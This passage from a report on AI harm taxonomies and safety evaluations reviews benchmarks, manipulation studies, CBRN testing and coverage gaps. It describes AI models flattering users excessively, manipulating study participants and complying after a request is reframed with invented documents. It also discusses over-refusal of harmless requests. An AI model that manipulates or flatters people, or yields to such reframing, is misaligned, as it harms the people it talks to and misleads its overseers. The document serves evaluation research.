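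**The worst member's score** is the right one to use when one failure is enough to cause the harm. An attacker who can choose between several methods will use the one that the model helps with most. But the worst of many small samples tends to look worse than its true rate by chance. If all twelve categories have a true failure rate of 10% and the team tests 50 items in each, the worst result will average about 17%. The team should retest that category with new items before acting on the exact figure.

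Testing only **a representative member** of a category saves the most work. OpenAI does this when it uses biology tests as indicators for chemical threats. The approach is sound if the members' scores rise and fall together across models and the representative is at least as dangerous as the rest. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) checked how closely eight safety benchmarks move together, using answers from up to 192 models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so either could replace the other in a rough ranking. AdvBench also tests refusal of harmful requests, but it grouped with a health benchmark instead, so a shared label was a poor guide to which tests were interchangeable. Past correlations also may not hold for a new kind of model, so the team should sometimes test the members it usually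 skips.

All three scores mislead if models that do well on one member of a category tend to do badly on another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had correlations of between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Averaging the two kinds of test could give similar scores to a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing. Weidener and colleagues saw a related effect in biology, where Grok 4.20 was the best of the models they tested at refusing risky requests while answering benign ones, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

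Merging categories loses little when the harms share a cause or a safeguard. If one filter screens requests about both poisons and explosives, disabling or repairing it affects both. Separate tests would partly measure the same thing twice. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code, which they interpreted as a sign of a few standard refusal templates. A team could reasonably test such a safeguard as one category, with all 600 items. It should still test the model's underlying abilities separately, because the model may know far more about poisons than explosives, and this would matter if someone stole it and ran it without the filter.

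### How far results differ inside real categories

Two large benchmarks have enough narrow categories to show results that broad ones would hide. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models on 5,694 prompts in 314 categories drawn from government and company policies. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrail models, which are filters that detect unsafe content, on more than 100,000 items in over 400 categories. It scored the filters by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsafe content a filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

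| Broad category | Model or filters | Strongest parts | Weakest parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions about people (AIR-Bench) | Claude 3 Sonnet, 70% refused on average | Social scoring, profiling and insurance: over 90% | Housing and employment: under 20% |
| Attacks on confidentiality (AIR-Bench) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Network intrusion: 100% | Spear phishing (deceptive messages to chosen targets): 50% |
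| Instagram's content rules (Poly-Guard) | Average of the 19 filters | Hate speech: F1 of 0.715 | Identity misrepresentation: F1 of 0.273 |

The first row matters to employers buying hiring tools. An employer who saw only the 70% average would assume that Claude 3 Sonnet usually declined to make hiring decisions, but it declined fewer than one in five requests for employment decisions. The average also combines social scoring, which the EU AI Act bans, with hiring, which the Act allows subject to its requirements for high-risk systems.

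AIR-Bench has only about 18 prompts per narrow category. At a true refusal rate of 20%, the margin of error is roughly 18 points, and the real margin is wider because many prompts are rewordings of five to ten originals. The gap of more than 70 points in the first row is too large to be noise, but a gap of 15 points between two narrow categories could easily be noise.

Some broad categories lose almost no information when their results are pooled. Zeng and colleagues found similarly low refusal rates for most kinds of advice in regulated industries, such as medicine, law and finance. A single refusal rate for the whole category would have been enough for most models, though Gemini 1.5 Pro refused medical questions more often than legal ones.

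Newer models' scores still vary by category. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), GPT-5 averages 0.93 on AIR-Bench and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.90. GPT-5 scores higher on system and operational risks (0.98 to 0.81) but lower on content safety (0.83 to 0.88). A buyer who chose by the average would get the weaker model for content safety.

An average can also hide a decline in one category. Kang and colleagues used Poly-Guard to compare four versions of LlamaGuard, Meta's filter, on 23 risk categories from Instagram. The average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, but the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth. Language models wrote Poly-Guard's test items, so some differences between categories may reflect how hard the generated examples are. This matters less for comparing LlamaGuard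 versions, which were all tested on the same items.

Despite these gaps, a benchmark may need only a few scores. Stewart and colleagues tried to predict held-out answers from 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Their best prediction from a single underlying trait had an error of 0.322. With three traits, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, the error fell to 0.258. Using seven, one for each type of harm, lowered it only to 0.255. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar pattern across their eight benchmarks, where one factor explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%.

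Both studies looked for patterns that many models share, so their methods would give little weight to one model's failure on one narrow subject, such as Claude 3 Sonnet's failure on housing. A few categories may be enough to compare models in general, but a company about to release a model should look for such narrow failures.

### Whether annotators can tell the categories apart

Fine-grained categories are useful only if people agree on what belongs in each one. The limited evidence suggests that agreement depends less on the number of categories than on what annotators have to judge.

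*SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, reports how often two people agreed when labeling 500 prompts. They agreed on 94.4% when deciding whether a prompt was harmful, and on 91.0% when the labels also covered the type of harm, with twelve classes in all. Of the 45 disagreements over the final label, 28 were about whether the prompt was harmful. The small drop in agreement probably understates the difficulty of choosing a category, because the annotators only had to accept or reject one that someone had already proposed.

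In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labeled 50 cases in which an AI agent had behaved unsafely. Their labels matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time on average for the source of the risk and the resulting harm, but only 67% of the time for the way the agent had failed. The cases and the annotators were the same, so the difference must lie in the labels. It is often fairly clear that an agent deleted a customer's files, but harder to say whether it misunderstood the instruction or failed to check its plan.

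Merging labels doesn't always produce agreement. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated prompts on a four-point scale of harm and mostly differed by a single step. After the researchers reduced the scale to safe or harmful, agreement beyond chance was still only 0.55 out of 1. They deliberately chose borderline prompts, which makes the figure lower than for ordinary ones. The study concerns levels of severity, so it is only indirect evidence about types of harm.

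Narrow categories may also make grading easier. Zeng and colleagues wrote separate grading instructions for each AIR-Bench category, and their AI grader's agreement with human graders was 0.86, compared with 0.69 in earlier work that used one fixed set of instructions. The figures come from different tests, but a grader would plausibly do better with instructions about loan decisions, for example, than with a general definition of harm.

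Disagreement between annotators can also show drafters which definitions to rewrite. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) lists nine harm types and 69 specific harms. While developing the list, the team collected more than 1,000 annotations of 39 real incidents, compared the annotators' choices week by week, and revised the definitions that caused disagreement.

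A team can also use fine categories to collect cases and broad ones to label them. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images and text, used 55 narrow classes to search for varied examples, then published labels for only 15 parent categories. Keeping the narrow class of each example as well would let someone divide the results again later.

### A rule for merging or dividing

A harm should have its own result if a model could fail badly on it while passing the merged category, and if that failure would change what someone has to do. Otherwise it is better to merge it, especially if it shares a safeguard with the other harms in the category and their results have moved together in past models.

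Before dividing a category, evaluators should check that annotators can place cases consistently and that each part will have enough items to test whether failures stay within the accepted rate. If a severe harm has too few items, they should write more or report it as untested, because merging it with other harms would hide the shortage. For a milder harm, a merged result is usually good enough.

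## Turning categories into evaluations

A framework can name a harm, define it carefully and require someone to assess it without anyone ever testing a model for it. OpenAI, for example, had a category for persuasion, dropped it, and later listed harmful manipulation in a second document but did not commit to any test for it.

Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe or do. Manipulation is persuasion that gets around people's reasoning, for example through false promises, guilt or invented deadlines. OpenAI's original category was persuasion, while the EU and Google chose the narrower category of manipulation. A test of persuasion can give a high score to a model that persuades people with good evidence, which is not the harm the EU and Google had in mind.

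### Manipulation as a category since 2023

OpenAI made persuasion one of four categories in its first *Preparedness Framework*, and in 2024 it reported persuasion tests for its o1 model. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) describes two of these tests. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to persuade someone with $100 to donate. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get its partner to say a secret codeword without noticing. Another AI model plays the target in both games, so no humans take part.

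OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead assigns it to the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. None of these measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI has to act. The company promised to keep publishing its Preparedness findings with each frontier release, but those findings no longer had to include persuasion. OpenAI could still run MakeMePay on every new model, but the framework would no longer require it to act on a high score.

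Three months later, the EU's Code of Practice put harmful manipulation on its mandatory list. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers must evaluate models in ways that show what they can do in practice. According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for AI agents, signatories had a year's grace before enforcement.

Google added a critical capability level for manipulation in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, define it as manipulative ability that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Two months later, Google published a result for its new model, Gemini 3 Pro.

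OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026 put manipulation back on one of the company's lists of risks. For each of the other three risks, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability and estimates the severity and probability of harm. For manipulation it offers only a paragraph, describing its approach as exploratory and saying it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk.

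| Date | Change | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI tracks persuasion | Required; o1's tests include two games between AI models |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion | No longer required by its framework |
| July 2025 | EU Code lists harmful manipulation | Signatories must assess the risk |
| September 2025 | Google adds a capability level | Required; Google publishes a result in November |
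| May 2026 | OpenAI lists harmful manipulation | No set test; OpenAI prefers monitoring after release |

This history suggests that a category does not produce a test by itself. Google DeepMind researchers reported persuasion tests in 2024, well before the company had a level for manipulation, and Flynn and colleagues say the level builds on earlier research into how AI models manipulate people. That research made the category possible, and once the category existed, Google had to compare Gemini 3 Pro with the level before it could judge the model acceptable to release.

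OpenAI already had persuasion tests when it dropped the category, so a complete lack of tests can't explain the decision. It could reasonably argue that a game played for pretend money provides little evidence about severe harm. But that is a reason to build a better test, and a year later the company still had no settled one. The EU Code seems to have changed what OpenAI lists more than what it has committed to test.

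### Google DeepMind's studies with people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes the methods behind Google's result. Its nine studies covered public policy, personal finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK (3,590), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). Google DeepMind (2026) calls these evaluations the foundation for how it tests its models for manipulation.

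Each participant first placed an opinion, such as which of two food supplements they preferred, on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. In roughly half of these chats, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other half, they told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

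Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or give up some of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could stake a small bonus on the investment plan they had just chosen. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

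Akbulut and colleagues measured four outcomes: whether people moved further towards a view they already favoured, switched sides, agreed to take a further step, or committed money.

| Subject | Gemini 3 Pro compared with the cards | Effect of telling it to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Both versions did better on three of the four measures | More people strengthened their view; no clear difference otherwise |
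| Public policy | Both versions did better on three of the four measures | No clear difference |
| Health | The manipulative version made more people switch sides; the other version strengthened fewer views than the cards did | More people switched sides |

An AI grader also looked for eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's responses when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet asking for manipulation did not clearly change more minds in the policy studies. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, and attacks on other groups with more. Counting manipulative sentences would be much cheaper for developers than recruiting thousands of people, but these results suggest that the count is a poor predictor of how much a model changes people's views.

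Results from one country also did not reliably predict results in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. A company that tested only Americans could easily misjudge the risk in other countries.

The main weakness of the studies is that they count any change of mind, whether manipulation or good evidence caused it. In the finance studies, for example, the researchers think people may simply have engaged more deeply with the technical details in a conversation than with cards. The comparison also depends on how good the cards are. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model did badly against them.

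### From a study to a release decision

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports in one sentence that the model was more effective than a baseline without generative AI, but showed no significant gain over earlier models and stayed below the alert threshold, the warning level Google sets ahead of a critical level. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

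That conclusion requires a large inference from the evidence. The critical level concerns severe harm, and no ethical experiment can cause severe harm to its participants, so Google has to decide how many extra petition signatures or $3 donations would indicate a danger on that scale. The comparison with earlier models could also miss a large total increase, because each model might be slightly more manipulative than the last without any single comparison showing a significant gain. A fixed alert threshold guards against this as long as Google doesn't raise it.

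Google also bases its decision on only part of what its researchers measured. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between harm from the process, meaning the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, and harm in the outcome. Google says its framework focuses on outcomes, so a model could make manipulative arguments whenever a user asked for them without getting any closer to the critical level.

Gemini 3 Pro seems to have been this kind of model. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) automatically tests whether models attempt persuasion on harmful topics, regardless of whether it works. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages to check the automated grader. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models attempted persuasion nearly every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. *Revisiting Frontier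 LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a later study by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested newer models. GPT and Claude models now almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without any trick to get past its safeguards.

Google had a manipulation level and had run a study of 10,101 people, yet it released a more compliant model than OpenAI, whose models improved after it dropped its own category. A company can therefore test a category thoroughly and still leave out an obvious safeguard, if its threshold doesn't cover the behaviour that the safeguard would prevent. This doesn't make Google's studies useless, because FAR.AI did not measure whether Gemini's arguments would work on anyone.

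### Nine tests that disagree

A developer that wants an automated test of manipulation can choose from many, and the result depends largely on which one it picks. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, using the same AI model as the target wherever a test needed one. Seven models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Among the five most advanced models, which regulators care most about, the average correlation was 0.00.

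Much of the disagreement comes from refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion and among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay, and each refusal scored zero. Its low score therefore reflects its unwillingness to manipulate when asked in this way and doesn't show whether it could.

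GPT-5.6 Sol refused less openly. In one test, models are told to write a paragraph supporting a false claim, and 64% of this model's paragraphs corrected the claim instead. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A regulator who saw only the overall score would think the model was weak at manipulation and miss how strong it would be for someone who got past its refusals.

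Developers can separate ability from willingness because they can test a model before its final safety training, which outside researchers usually can't do. This is a good reason for developers to run the tests themselves. To restore a useful category, OpenAI would therefore need several tasks, a version of the model that does not refuse, and a separate count of refusals for the version it plans to release. Bringing back its old games would not be enough.

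Refusals don't account for all of the disagreement, since the average correlation rises only to 0.34 without them. The group also cites a study of six models in six manipulation settings, where the rankings hardly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.055. Talking someone out of money and planting a codeword in a conversation may be different skills, in which case "manipulation" is a broad category that needs more than one result.

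### Whether manipulation can be tested before release

OpenAI argues that many of these risks, such as influence operations, are best addressed through measures like monitoring after release. An influence operation depends on factors outside the model, including how many fake accounts the operators control and whether real people share their posts. Each message may be harmless by itself. A developer monitoring its own service can notice one customer producing thousands of similar posts under different names, but a test of the model's writing would miss this.

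Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge limits that support part of this argument. Their studies cover conversations between one person and one model, but not groups or people who use a model to write campaign material.

The researchers give other reasons for testing first. Developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release, and the researchers regard an attempt to manipulate someone as harmful whether or not it succeeds. They also think that small effects on individuals can indicate a larger risk to society. Monitoring, by contrast, finds manipulation only after it has reached people. It works poorly if the target is a minister or a chief executive, because one private conversation leaves no pattern of mass posting to detect, and it doesn't work at all on a stolen model running on someone else's computers.

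The more serious objection to testing with people is that it is expensive. The nine studies averaged about 1,120 participants each. A developer that ran three studies of that size in each of the EU's 27 member states would need about 91,000 people to test one model. The differences between India, the UK and the US suggest that some of this repetition would be worthwhile, but no company could do all of it before every release. A developer could instead run large studies occasionally and smaller ones in between to check whether a new model had changed much.

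Both sides are right about different parts of the category. OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, and monitoring makes sense for those. The EU Code also covers the manipulation of a few powerful decision-makers, which is much closer to what Akbulut and colleagues tested. If OpenAI split the category, it could keep monitoring for campaigns and set a test and a threshold for one-to-one conversations. While the two are combined, the company can use an argument about campaigns to justify not testing conversations either.

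### Biology as the stand-in for CBRN

OpenAI does have tests for its CBRN category, but it prioritizes biology, and it says that no one can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, and the focus on biology weakens this precaution. The precaution leads to stronger safeguards when biology test results are uncertain, but it never applies to nuclear weapons, where uncertainty is greatest, because OpenAI has set no threshold for them.

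Google's framework does not specify whether any of its CBRN scenarios is nuclear, but its report on Gemini 3 Pro shows that the company tested for nuclear risks. Experts tried to get the model to help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, and compared its answers with what someone could find on the web. In the first three areas, the model mostly saved time, and its answers lacked workable detail. Google found that the model's nuclear answers were "generally accurate and actionable" but added little to what was already online. Outside testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four levels, and judged its answers too incomplete to give significant help.

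These results are evidence against using biology results to represent the whole category. A tester who had seen only the vague biology answers would not have predicted actionable nuclear ones. The results also show that a company can learn something about nuclear risk without a fully classified programme, because comparing an answer with the public web doesn't require secret knowledge. OpenAI's objection still holds for information that isn't on the public web, because a tester without clearance has nothing to check it against.

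Even at Google, the evidence is strongest for biology. The multiple-choice results in the report cover biology and chemistry. The only trial in a real laboratory compared novices using AI models with novices using just the internet. It concerned a biological threat, used the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, and produced preliminary results. The single verdict "CBRN: level not reached" therefore rests on much stronger evidence for some weapons than for others.

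That verdict also depends on when Google set the threshold. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on one of the biology benchmarks but did not reach the threshold, because Google had changed its framework in between. Anyone who compared only the two verdicts would wrongly conclude that the newer model knew less. Google kept its safeguards in place and says the new version of the framework better reflects real-world harm.

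### What public benchmarks cover

Developers that lack a test of their own may turn to public benchmarks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well these match the EU Code. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, most of which the leading developers commonly use, and sorted them by the 13 capabilities and nine propensities that the Code lists as possible sources of risk.

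Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions. The team then tried three AI models as labellers and used the one that agreed most with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full set. A question could have several labels.

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
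| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Hallucination accounts for 54% of the questions and bias for 29%. Prandi and colleagues prefer to calculate each category's share within each of the six benchmarks and then average those shares, so that the largest benchmark doesn't dominate. This gives 61.6% for hallucination and 17.2% for bias. Bias falls so much because 96% of the bias questions come from one benchmark, BBQ. No question tested whether models collude or come into conflict with other AI systems.

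They then grouped these labels under the Code's four main risks, which produced misleading numbers. Harmful manipulation appears to have 88.2% coverage, against 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The high figure comes from counting hallucination and bias as parts of manipulation. Only the 642 questions in the table, or 0.3% of the total, test manipulation directly.

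Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, where any wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination. But getting the date of a battle wrong is not manipulation. A skilled manipulator would probably know a great deal and do well on the exam, so models with better scores may even be more capable of manipulation. A developer could truthfully report running more than 100,000 questions relevant to manipulation and still know almost nothing about whether its model can manipulate people.

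The zeros also call for some caution. The team chose benchmarks that developers often cite, and most of these measure general knowledge or reasoning. It left out confidential tests by outside evaluators and SecureBio, a biology test that, by the team's own count, both OpenAI and Anthropic used. The audit shows that the best-known public benchmarks can't support a claim of compliance with the Code, but developers and outside evaluators may still have been testing for these risks in other ways.

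### What researchers have built since

Newer benchmarks fill some of these gaps. *Boiling the Frog* includes scenarios written for the Code's loss-of-control category, and reports that attempts to make AI agents act unsafely in them succeeded 94.0% of the time. It checks for unsafe results that persist in the agent's work, which are much closer to the harm than answers to exam questions are. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that agent benchmarks reach contradictory conclusions because they cover different risks and test for them differently.

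The Systemic Risk Index is the most direct successor to the audit. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) organised it around the Code's four risks in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and tested 18 models. Because a model may have seen a public item in training, they left the original wording out of the scores and used reworded versions and realistic scenarios containing the same request.

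Readers can switch between a model's average score and a score based on its worst response to each item. The worst-case scores are 15 to 37 points lower on a 100-point scale. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72, but Llama's worst-case score is 36 and Gemma's is 50. Despite the similar averages, a user who can rephrase a request several times will find Llama much easier to misuse.

Manipulation was again the hardest category to test. A human rater checked whether the rewritten items still tested the same harm as the originals. Emmerson and colleagues report that 96% of the loss-of-control items and 92% of the cyber items did, but only 67% of the manipulation items. For simple paraphrases of manipulation items, the figure was 50%, though this comes from just eight pairs, so the true rate could be quite different. The harm in a manipulative message may lie in its wording, so paraphrasing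 can remove it, whereas a request for a bomb recipe is still harmful when reworded.

The index also grades what models write without testing whether it persuades people. In one example, a model first refuses to plan a propaganda campaign against feminist movements, then agrees when the same request includes a job title and invented documents. This is useful evidence about the model's safeguards, but studies with people would be needed to find out whether the campaign would change any minds.

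### A checklist for spotting paper categories

Readers of a framework or a model report can use these questions to tell whether a category has a working test or is only listed.

1. Has the developer published a result for a named model? A definition or a promise of further research is not a result.
2. Would a model that was good at causing this harm look worse on the test than a harmless one? An exam that counts wrong answers as hallucinations fails this question for manipulation.
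3. Which members of the category have results of their own? For CBRN, ask for the nuclear result by itself.
4. Did the developer set the threshold before it saw the score, and is it the same threshold as for the previous model?
5. What must the developer do if the model crosses the threshold, and who decides whether it has?
6. Does the report count refusals separately from failed attempts, including indirect refusals such as correcting a false claim? If not, a low score could mean that the model is incapable or merely unwilling.
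7. Do at least two different tasks give a similar answer? If they disagree, the category may contain harms that need separate results.
8. If the developer relies on monitoring after release, what exactly is it looking for, and what finding would make it restrict the model?

A category without a result, a threshold or a consequence has no practical effect, unless the developer has a good answer to the question about monitoring. Google's manipulation category has all three, though the threshold is exploratory and the test also counts honest persuasion. OpenAI's manipulation category has neither a capability tier nor a set test. OpenAI names monitoring as its main safeguard, but its framework does not specify how much manipulation the company would have to find before restricting a model.

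## Finding the risks that no category covers

Better tests only help with harms that a framework already names. To find the harms it leaves out, a drafter or reviewer can take three steps:

1. Compare the framework's list with a wider taxonomy, and look into every entry that is missing.
2. Run past incidents through the framework, and check whether any category would have made someone act in time.
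3. Write scenarios that cross the lines between categories, and follow them from start to finish.

A taxonomy can include harms that have never made the news, and incident records contain harms that experts neglected. The scenarios are worth the extra work because neither source gives much information about what happens when two kinds of harm combine.

### Comparing the list with a wider one

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a good place to start because of how Slattery and colleagues built it. They searched academic databases using inclusion rules set in advance, asked experts whose work they found to suggest more sources, and checked both the works each source cited and the works that cited it. They copied out each risk with its page number and tried to place it in an existing classification. When a risk didn't fit, they changed the classification and tried again. A drafter can do the same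 on a small scale by treating a harm that fits nowhere as a reason to change the list.

The average document mentioned only eight of the repository's 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 19. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the documents, overreliance on AI in 32%, and risks from several AI systems interacting in 5%. These figures come from the version with 65 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine more documents in December 2025, and in March 2026 Slattery and colleagues reported a total of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

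*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is more useful for checking a framework against what governments and companies prohibit. Its team read eight government policies from the EU, the US and China and 16 policies from nine AI companies, line by line and without using language models. They identified 314 specific risks, which AIR-Bench later used, and grouped them under 45 broader headings.

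Only four of the 45 headings appear in every company's policies: privacy violations, types of sensitive data, harassment, and a general heading for other crimes. The paper gives the number of headings shared by all three governments as seven but lists ten. Companies that share a heading can still differ in what they list under it. Harassment covers 11 specific acts, from threats to publishing someone's private details, and no company named more than six of them.

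### What a missing entry proves

A missing entry shows only that a reader found no mention of the harm, and the company may still prohibit it. Mistral's policies, for instance, named none of the societal risks in AIR 2024 and relied on a broad ban on illegal content. Some entries are missing for a good reason. Stability AI, a leading maker of image generators, was the only company to name non-consensual nudity, but a company that sold only text models had less need to. Other entries don't belong on most lists. Chinese companies' policies mention "subverting state power", and *AIR 2024* describes the pressure to prevent this as censorship.

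A document can list a risk without requiring anyone to act on it. *AIR 2024* found 23 of its headings in the AI Act and EU data protection law, but only seven came with mandatory requirements in the Act. Many of the others came from recitals, which explain an EU law but are not binding.

A reviewer can record this difference by giving each entry a score instead of a tick. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, policies and similar instruments against 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 meant the instrument did not mention the risk, 1 that it mentioned it, 2 that it had some provisions to reduce it, and 3 that it also had a means of enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to zero. The scale is worth copying, but the exact average matters less because the scores are one person's judgments.

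Counting by machine is faster but less reliable. For CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort more than 950 governance documents by the MIT subdomains. "Governance failure" was among the most covered subdomains and multi-agent risks among the least. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the result for "governance failure" is unreliable because the model interpreted that subdomain poorly. It adds that a subdomain may have little coverage simply because AI legislation is new. A reviewer should therefore read the passages behind a count before calling anything a gap.

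For example, the four risks specified in the EU Code of Practice touch, by a rough count, five of the 24 MIT subdomains, fewer than the average document does. Because the Code concerns large-scale risks from a small number of models, this narrow coverage is a problem only if nobody else has a duty to deal with the other 19 subdomains. The table covers four of those 19.

| Subdomain outside the Code's four risks | Other duties under the AI Act | Is there a gap? |
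|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | Makers of the most capable models must keep them secure | Probably not |
| Unfair discrimination | High-risk duties, for listed uses such as hiring | Yes, for unlisted uses such as salary advice |
| Multi-agent risks | None specific, though loss of control may cover some cases | Unclear until someone writes out the cases |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Telling people that they are talking to an AI; a ban on exploiting certain vulnerable groups | Yes, for most users |

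### Running past incidents through the list

The mix of risks in experts' lists differs from the mix in real incidents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers describe in model cards (the information pages published with models), an early version of the MIT repository, and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI.

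| Kind of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| False or misleading information | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents, about three times their share of the risks in the later MIT repository. Rao and colleagues suggest that experts overlook these harms because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. Developers' own lists of risks are an especially poor guide. In about 85% of the model cards with a risk section, that section contained nothing substantive, mostly because the developer had left the template unchanged.

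Incident records also miss some harms. Journalists report a deepfake scam with a named victim much more readily than a gradual decline in job quality, so the low figure for social and economic harm doesn't show that researchers worry too much about it. The records also end in January 2025, before AI agents were common. A language model sorted the incidents, and its labels matched human ones 83% of the time when the team tested it on the MIT repository, so small differences between rows are unreliable.

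A reviewer needs only a few cases from each subdomain, not hundreds. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a free tool that makes them easier to pick by showing catalogued risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. For each case, the reviewer should ask which category it belongs to, whether it would have reached the threshold, and at what stage someone had to act. Each of the next three cases fails on a different one of these questions.

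### Emotional reliance, a harm that builds slowly

Some people come to depend on a chatbot for comfort or company, and may withdraw from their friends and family as a result. The harm builds up over many messages, so there is rarely a single event for a journalist to report.

OpenAI discussed emotional reliance as a subject for further study in August 2024, in its system card for GPT-4o (the safety report published with the model). In April 2025, the company withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering. It later acknowledged that such behaviour could encourage emotional over-reliance, and that it had no specific release test for flattery. It added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models in October 2025, 14 months after the system card. OpenAI estimated then that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's some 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people,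 showed signs of heightened attachment to it.

Emotional reliance could hardly have become a tracked category, because OpenAI's criteria for those categories exclude harms that build slowly enough for people to correct. But OpenAI could have started testing for it routinely in 2024, which would have been a much smaller step. A reviewer can find gaps like this without an outside taxonomy by listing the risks a company has described in its own publications and crossing off the ones it tests for.

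The new test may still miss part of the harm. Grading a model's replies can show whether it encourages people to depend on it. Finding out whether they do depend on it, and whether they are worse off, means following them for months.

### Sexualised deepfakes, a use that was not on the list

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. The European Commission opened an investigation under its rules for large online platforms. The AI Act was less help because it dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring people to label them, and that duty did not apply until August 2026. A label also does very little for the person in the picture, who is harmed even if every viewer knows the image is fake.

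In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to add a ban on using AI to make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. The same agreement postponed the high-risk duties.

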